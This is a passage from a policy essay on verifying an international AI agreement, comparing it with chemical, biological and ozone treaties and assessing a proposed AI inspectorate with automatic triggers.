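Having few suppliers mainly helps governments control new chips and does little about the millions that companies already own. Khan's network shows that a small group of suppliers can also lose control once others have the designs. The five governments disagree about how much trade to give up, as CoCom's members did.

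### How chemical rules reach private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons completely but lets the chemical industry keep using substances that could help make them. It does this with three lists, called *schedules*, and with yearly quantities above which a plant must declare its work or accept inspections.

| Category | Example | Plant must declare above | Routine inspections above |
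|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and chemicals very close to them | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne for most chemicals | 10 tonnes for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large amounts | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
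| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A treaty binds governments, not companies, so every member has to pass a law that applies the ban to everyone on its territory. The United States did this through a 1998 act and Commerce Department regulations. Companies send their figures to the government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants, escorted by government officials. Before the pandemic, the inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial plants, giving two days' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five for Schedule 3.

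AI law could work the same way. Developers and data centres would report to their own government, which would report to an international body, and national courts would punish false declarations. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the American law of 1998 as a precedent. Like the chemical schedules, AI rules could also have several levels, based on compute, with a simple declaration at the lowest and frequent inspections at the highest.

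Quantity limits suit chemicals better than compute. The amount of sarin needed for an attack hardly changes, so a limit set in 1997 still makes sense, but a compute limit would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Inspectors can also test a sample for a banned chemical, while no comparable test shows what a chip has been computing.

### The inspections nobody has requested

The chemical convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the *challenge inspection*, which any member can request at any site in another member country. Inspectors can arrive at short notice unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them. Wasil and colleagues say that the accused country can't refuse, and that these inspections have played a crucial role in the convention's success.

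No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection, Baker and colleagues note, citing a source from 2021. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can check this or knows how well such an inspection would work against a hostile government. Some countries would probably refuse to let inspectors in. An American law of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, whatever the convention says.

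A country has several reasons not to request an inspection. It has to accuse another government openly, may reveal how its spies found the site, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused country can also request an inspection in return. An AI agreement that relied on such requests would have the same problems, and the United States and China would each have thousands of sensitive sites to worry about.

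Syria shows how little inspectors can do when a powerful country protects the violator. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW investigated and suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia vetoed stronger action in the UN Security Council. The consequences for Syria were weak and came late, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says that the OPCW's layers of declarations, inspections and sampling provide clear consequences for cheating. The paper also says that these layers make covert programmes hard to maintain, which may be true in many countries.

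The convention has still done a lot. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. These results depended mostly on countries that wanted to comply and could now prove it to each other.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Members are supposed to file yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody verifies them. A support unit that governments set up in 2006 had only three full-time staff.

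The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people and produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox, according to Wasil and colleagues. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and no inspector had the right to check. The size of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

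Biopreparat also suggests that relying on whistleblowers is risky. Most of its staff probably didn't know its real purpose, but if 500 did, they kept the secret for about 8,000 person-years between 1973 and 1989, when Pasechnik exposed it. That suggests each had roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, compared with the 1 in 50 assumed in the previous section's example. Leaving the Soviet Union was dangerous, and engineers at an American AI company can talk to a journalist much more easily. But the lower figure may be more realistic for a secret military project in an authoritarian country.

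Experts began studying ways to verify the convention in 1991, and negotiators had a draft protocol ten years later. The United States rejected it. The American ambassador said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and officials also worried about the trade secrets of American companies. More intrusive inspections would have eased the first concern but worsened the second, as in the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

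Negotiators on AI would probably hear both complaints. But AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen but can't train a frontier model.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations has joined it, and members have ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered.

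The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members couldn't buy CFCs from non-members or sell CFCs to them, and they stopped importing products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost more customers and suppliers each time another one joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer members have put more than $4 billion into a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after governments agreed to create the fund.

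It also helped that companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and later sold the replacements. American officials at the time estimated that phasing out CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same.

AI differs in this last respect, since neither country in Gan's game gains by stopping alone. A company that gives up frontier development also has no equivalent product to sell instead. It could keep selling its existing models, or narrower systems for tasks such as drug discovery, but customers who want the most capable model would go elsewhere.

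The trade rules and the fund would be easier to copy. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips or computing time to non-members and give members cheap access to safe models. This would put strong pressure on the many countries that can't make their own chips, but much less on the United States, which designs most AI chips, or on China, which is building its own industry.

CFC cheating also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the cheating without permission to enter any factories, which wouldn't be possible with a secret training run.

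### An AI inspectorate with automatic triggers

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new inspection body with institutions modelled on the OPCW's. The paper came from the same April 2026 workshop as Wan and colleagues' studies of arms control. The body would mainly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns continuously, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit others when the data looked suspicious or a member asked. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

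Andersson Sundén and colleagues base the plan on 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties among many countries, an international body carried out inspections in 47 percent of cases. They call this a strong precedent for an international inspectorate, but more than half of the arrangements in those treaties worked some other way. Since the strictest inspections have come from treaties between two countries, the United States and China might do better to start by inspecting each other and let other countries join later.

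Automatic triggers are a good way to overcome the reluctance that has kept governments from using challenge inspections. How well they work would depend on the number of false alarms and how governments respond to them. Suppose the inspectorate monitors 1,000 data centres, and each has a 1 percent chance a month of looking suspicious for an innocent reason. Inspectors would then have to check about 120 false alarms a year, half as many visits as the OPCW makes to industrial plants. That would be manageable if everyone treated the visits as routine, but the agreement might collapse within a year if governments treated each alarm as evidence of cheating.

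The triggers could miss most cheating and still be useful. If they had a 10 percent chance each month of flagging a real violation, and inspectors then confirmed half of those cases, the chance of a confirmed violation would be about 5 percent a month. In Gan's example, this is enough to deter cheating for the first 15 months of a pause. It would therefore make sense to set the triggers to produce few false alarms, even if they catch fewer cheaters. They would miss small hidden sites. A cheater wouldn't volunteer its data, and if it knew what set off an alarm, it could spread its work over several sites to stay below the limit.

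The accused country could also refuse to let inspectors in. Andersson Sundén and colleagues designed the triggers partly for violators with a powerful protector, but in AI the most likely violators are the great powers, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. A refusal would at least be a warning, and the other country could respond by restarting development, as in Gan's game.

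AI inspectors would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 300 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about as much as the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2022. Governments could easily afford this, though they might find it awkward to pay AI inspectors several times as much as nuclear ones. The OPCW makes most of its staff leave after seven years, a rule that a new inspectorate should avoid.

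Keeping the rules up to date could be harder. After a 2018 attack in Britain with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took two years to add such agents to its schedules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all members without a new treaty. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower its compute thresholds, although the United States and China would probably each demand a veto.
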